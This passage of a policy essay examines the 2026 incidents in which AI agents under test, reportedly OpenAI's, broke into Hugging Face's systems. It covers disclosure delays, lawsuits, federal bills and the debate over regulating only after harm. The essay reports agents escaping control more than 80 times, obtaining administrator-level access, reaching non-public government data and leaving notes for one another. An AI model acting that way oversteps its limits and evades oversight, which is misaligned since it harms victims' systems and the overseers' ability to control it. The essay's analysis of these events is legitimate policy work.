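|---|---|---|
| Victims | Hugging Face | Three organisations |
| Reported harm | Access to private data and passwords | Access to live systems |
| First break-in | July 11 | April |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| Developer identified its own models | July 20 | July 24 |
| Developer told the public | July 21 | July 30 |
| Delay from first break-in | 10 days | At least three months |

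Nearly all of Anthropic's delay came before it knew there was anything to report. It then took three days to notify the victims, by its own account, and another three to tell the public. The new state laws require a report within 72 hours or 15 days, but a deadline that starts at discovery would hardly have shortened the overall delay. A duty to review test records regularly could have uncovered the break-ins in the spring. At OpenAI, some staff had seen part of the problem six weeks before the attack, so a reporting duty might have helped there if it covered warning signs as well as actual harm.

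More incidents have emerged since. According to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's account of California's complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack. Some of the foreign government databases in the complaint held sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

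Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that other AI companies have also disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On September 16 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to lean towards openness even when unsure how much an incident mattered. The framework is voluntary, so the public still depends largely on companies to report their own failures.

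### The official response

Between August and November, officials and private groups responded in ways that differed greatly in legal force.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| August | Fifteen states demand answers from OpenAI | A request |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Can gather evidence but cannot punish |
| September 9 | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules | None |
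| September 29 | President Trump and six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary |
| September 29 | A nonprofit sues OpenAI | Binding if the court grants an order |
| September 30 | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into AI companies | Could lead to enforcement |
| October | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | OpenAI must provide information |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Binding if the state wins |

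The states first demanded transparency from OpenAI. According to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, the coalition attributes the attack to testing a model without adequate safeguards or oversight. Multiple attorneys general have since said they are investigating.

Axios reported that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the break-ins did not prompt the inquiry, though they may have widened its scope. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory rules, but that call puts no obligation on the company until Congress acts.

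The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The administration had also relied on voluntary measures before the Hugging Face attack. In June, Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

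### Whether anyone paid

By early December, existing liability law had produced no reported compensation or penalty for the break-ins. The Hugging Face break-in should have been an easy case by Steven Shavell's criteria, because the victim was known and the developer had admitted its role and could afford to pay. But someone also has to sue, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Victims that have not noticed a break-in are even less likely to sue.

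A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology brought the first case over the attack. It argues that OpenAI plainly broke California law by failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group was not a victim of the attack and is asking for a court order to prevent further intrusions. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

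The difficult legal question is intent. The suit relies partly on a California law against knowingly accessing someone else's computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Delangue said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The nonprofit's founder, Tyler Whitmer, replies that a law should still apply when an AI system did the act. If courts disagree with him, existing law will have a gap where AI agents act on their own, and some members of Congress seem to expect one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack into computers.

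California's suit avoids part of this problem because it concerns how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is suing under an unfair competition law and the old doctrine of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. OpenAI's spokesman said the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

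The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled, and a million misled users would bring the total to $5 billion. The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations, and a company deciding how much to spend on safety could not have predicted it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer criticized liability for this kind of uncertainty.

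California also wants OpenAI to give up any profit from the alleged misconduct. That profit may be hard to calculate because the agents broke out during tests, not while serving paying customers. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

AI companies have faced more lawsuits over alleged injuries to people than over security incidents. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. People affected by a February mass shooting in British Columbia have filed more than 30 suits against the company. Whether or not these cases succeed, bereaved families have a stronger reason to sue than a company whose passwords were exposed.

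### The federal bills

Congress was already working on AI safety when the incidents became public. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day. If the draft had been law and a court had treated OpenAI's faulty containment as one violation lasting from May 26 to July 19, the maximum fine would have been $55 million.

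In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and another industry group supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO criticised its preemption clause. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote on June 16 to oppose the freeze. They expected technology companies to use it in court to challenge other state laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum.

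| Bill | First public | Main duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, House draft | June 4 | Safety plans, audits every six months, daily fines | No state rules on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 23 | Safety plans, incident reports, outside assessment, emergency orders | No new state duties on risk disclosure, audits or incident reports |
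| Senate draft | September | Duty of care, government power to block releases | Federal law overrides them |
| Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | November 19 | Wider incident reporting, audits of AI that helps build its successors | Only weaker state laws give way |

The June draft was split into smaller bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Because the act grew out of the June draft, the attack cannot explain why it was written.

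The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order that could suspend the development, internal use and release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". But Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas the bill covers. It would leave general laws and protections for minors in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

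The incidents may have influenced the Senate draft more. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in court. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, notes that nobody had published a text and that the senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

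Cruz's involvement is surprising because a power to block releases is close to the prior approval he attacked in 2025. He may have changed his mind after seeing the damage, as the third test for self-deception predicts. But the draft would also override state AI laws, as he had wanted to do all along, and he said the talks were about biological and nuclear threats rather than escaped agents. He may have accepted federal duties in exchange for removing state ones.

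Trahan's rewrite would replace Section 9(b) with floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. By late November she had released only a section-by-section outline, Broadband Breakfast reports, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The incidents may explain why the new version expands incident reporting. The change on state laws probably has more to do with the election two weeks earlier, which gave Trahan's party control of the House from January and made a Republican co-author less necessary.

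### The cost objection after July

About six weeks after OpenAI's admission, the Trump administration urged other countries to avoid new AI rules. At a meeting of the G20 group of large economies, Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, promoted a set of commitments called the Carolina Principles. Governments that sign would write new rules only for problems that existing law cannot handle. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reports that officials presented this as a way to stay competitive. China had reportedly signed but had not confirmed it. At the same event, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged governments to establish safety testing.

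The principles are close to a general policy of regulating after harm. Their exception for new problems could be important because it might well cover an AI agent that breaks into a company without any human instruction. But before using the exception, a government would have to know that existing law had failed, and the California cases that could establish this may take years.

On September 29, the day he signed the accord on safety controls, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His signature suggests he did not think the danger was imaginary. Even after visible incidents that should have revived any suppressed worry, his administration objected to binding rules, mostly citing growth and competition with China. This fits a settled judgment about the drawbacks of regulation better than self-deception, though the incidents were small enough that someone inclined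 to discount the danger could dismiss them.

California had more to lose from a conflict with the industry than any other state. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California's attorney general was nonetheless the first to sue OpenAI over the cyberattacks, which suggests that fear of lost revenue does not reliably silence officials. However, a lawsuit against one company puts less state revenue at risk than a strict licensing law, so the case does not prove that California would accept revenue losses of any size.

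### The November elections

On November 3 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called them a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

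The result is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk, because the question combined two subjects. A voter angry that a data centre had raised local electricity bills and a voter afraid of rogue agents would have given the same answer. So would a voter who wanted more data centres for the jobs they bring, since the question asked how much the issue mattered, not which side the voter took.

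The actions of voters and legislators suggest that data centres mattered a lot. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the energy costs of data centres. No bill on frontier AI safety had got as far.

An earlier survey gives better evidence of public opinion on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The results were public by mid-June, before the break-ins came to light, so the incidents cannot have created this majority. The question did not cover which harms people wanted the government to address, or what they would give up to prevent them.

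Some winners had campaigned on AI. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with fines for breaking them. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, proposes to ban superintelligence and create an independent safety agency.

The new majorities are too small to make law alone. If every member votes, overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote. A binding safety law would therefore need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress.

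### What the response says about waiting

California sued 118 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. That is reasonably quick for a complex lawsuit, and four months is too short to expect a major federal statute. But by early December the federal government had imposed no new duties on AI developers, and California's new auditing laws regulate only the auditors.

Federal agencies moved faster when they already had the necessary powers. On October 29, The New York Times reported that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company already suspected of helping to send restricted chips to China, was a Chinese intelligence asset. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies on November 23, less than four weeks later. The department had investigated the company for months without restricting it, so officials do not always use the powers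 they have. But an agency without those powers has to wait for Congress. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would create such a power for AI models, but they would help in the next incident only if Congress had already passed the act.

The responses also differed in whether they covered companies' internal work. The Senate draft's main feature, a power to block releases, would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. California's suit and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do reach internal work, but the orders require an imminent catastrophic risk. It is doubtful that anyone would have recognised such a risk in late May, when the OpenAI team saw agents leaving notes for one another.

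John Cochrane cites aviation safety as an example of responding to problems as they occur. A permanent federal agency investigates American plane crashes and can compel companies to produce evidence. The nearest new body for AI in Congress is a caucus of more than two dozen House members, launched in November. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to find out why through its members' contacts in industry and government.

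Supporters of waiting could fairly object that near misses are a poor test of their approach. Nobody died, the main victim could keep operating, and legislators rarely act quickly on damage of that size. A worse incident would probably have produced a faster law. OpenAI and Anthropic also learned from the break-ins without being forced to, tightening their safeguards and pausing some of their work. Learning this way may be acceptable for harms that come in small amounts, such as stolen data.

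The case for waiting until harm occurs is weaker where the first serious harm could be a catastrophe. The low damage is also poor evidence of what the agents could have done, because they had obtained administrator-level access across several parts of Hugging Face's systems but were after test answers. However, OpenAI was running them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so the incident may make those products look more dangerous than they are.

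Slow lawmaking also strengthens the case for acting at once in the earlier two-year example. If passing the rule took the whole second year, the cost of waiting would rise to 400p and the threshold would fall from 5% to about 2.6%. The events of 2026 do not show how long the delay would be, but they give little reason to assume it is zero.

Delay could also make a rule less useful. OpenAI expects many other models, including freely downloadable ones, to become about as capable as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If Congress acts only after that happens, it can still regulate OpenAI's tests, but it will have much less control over copies that anyone can run.
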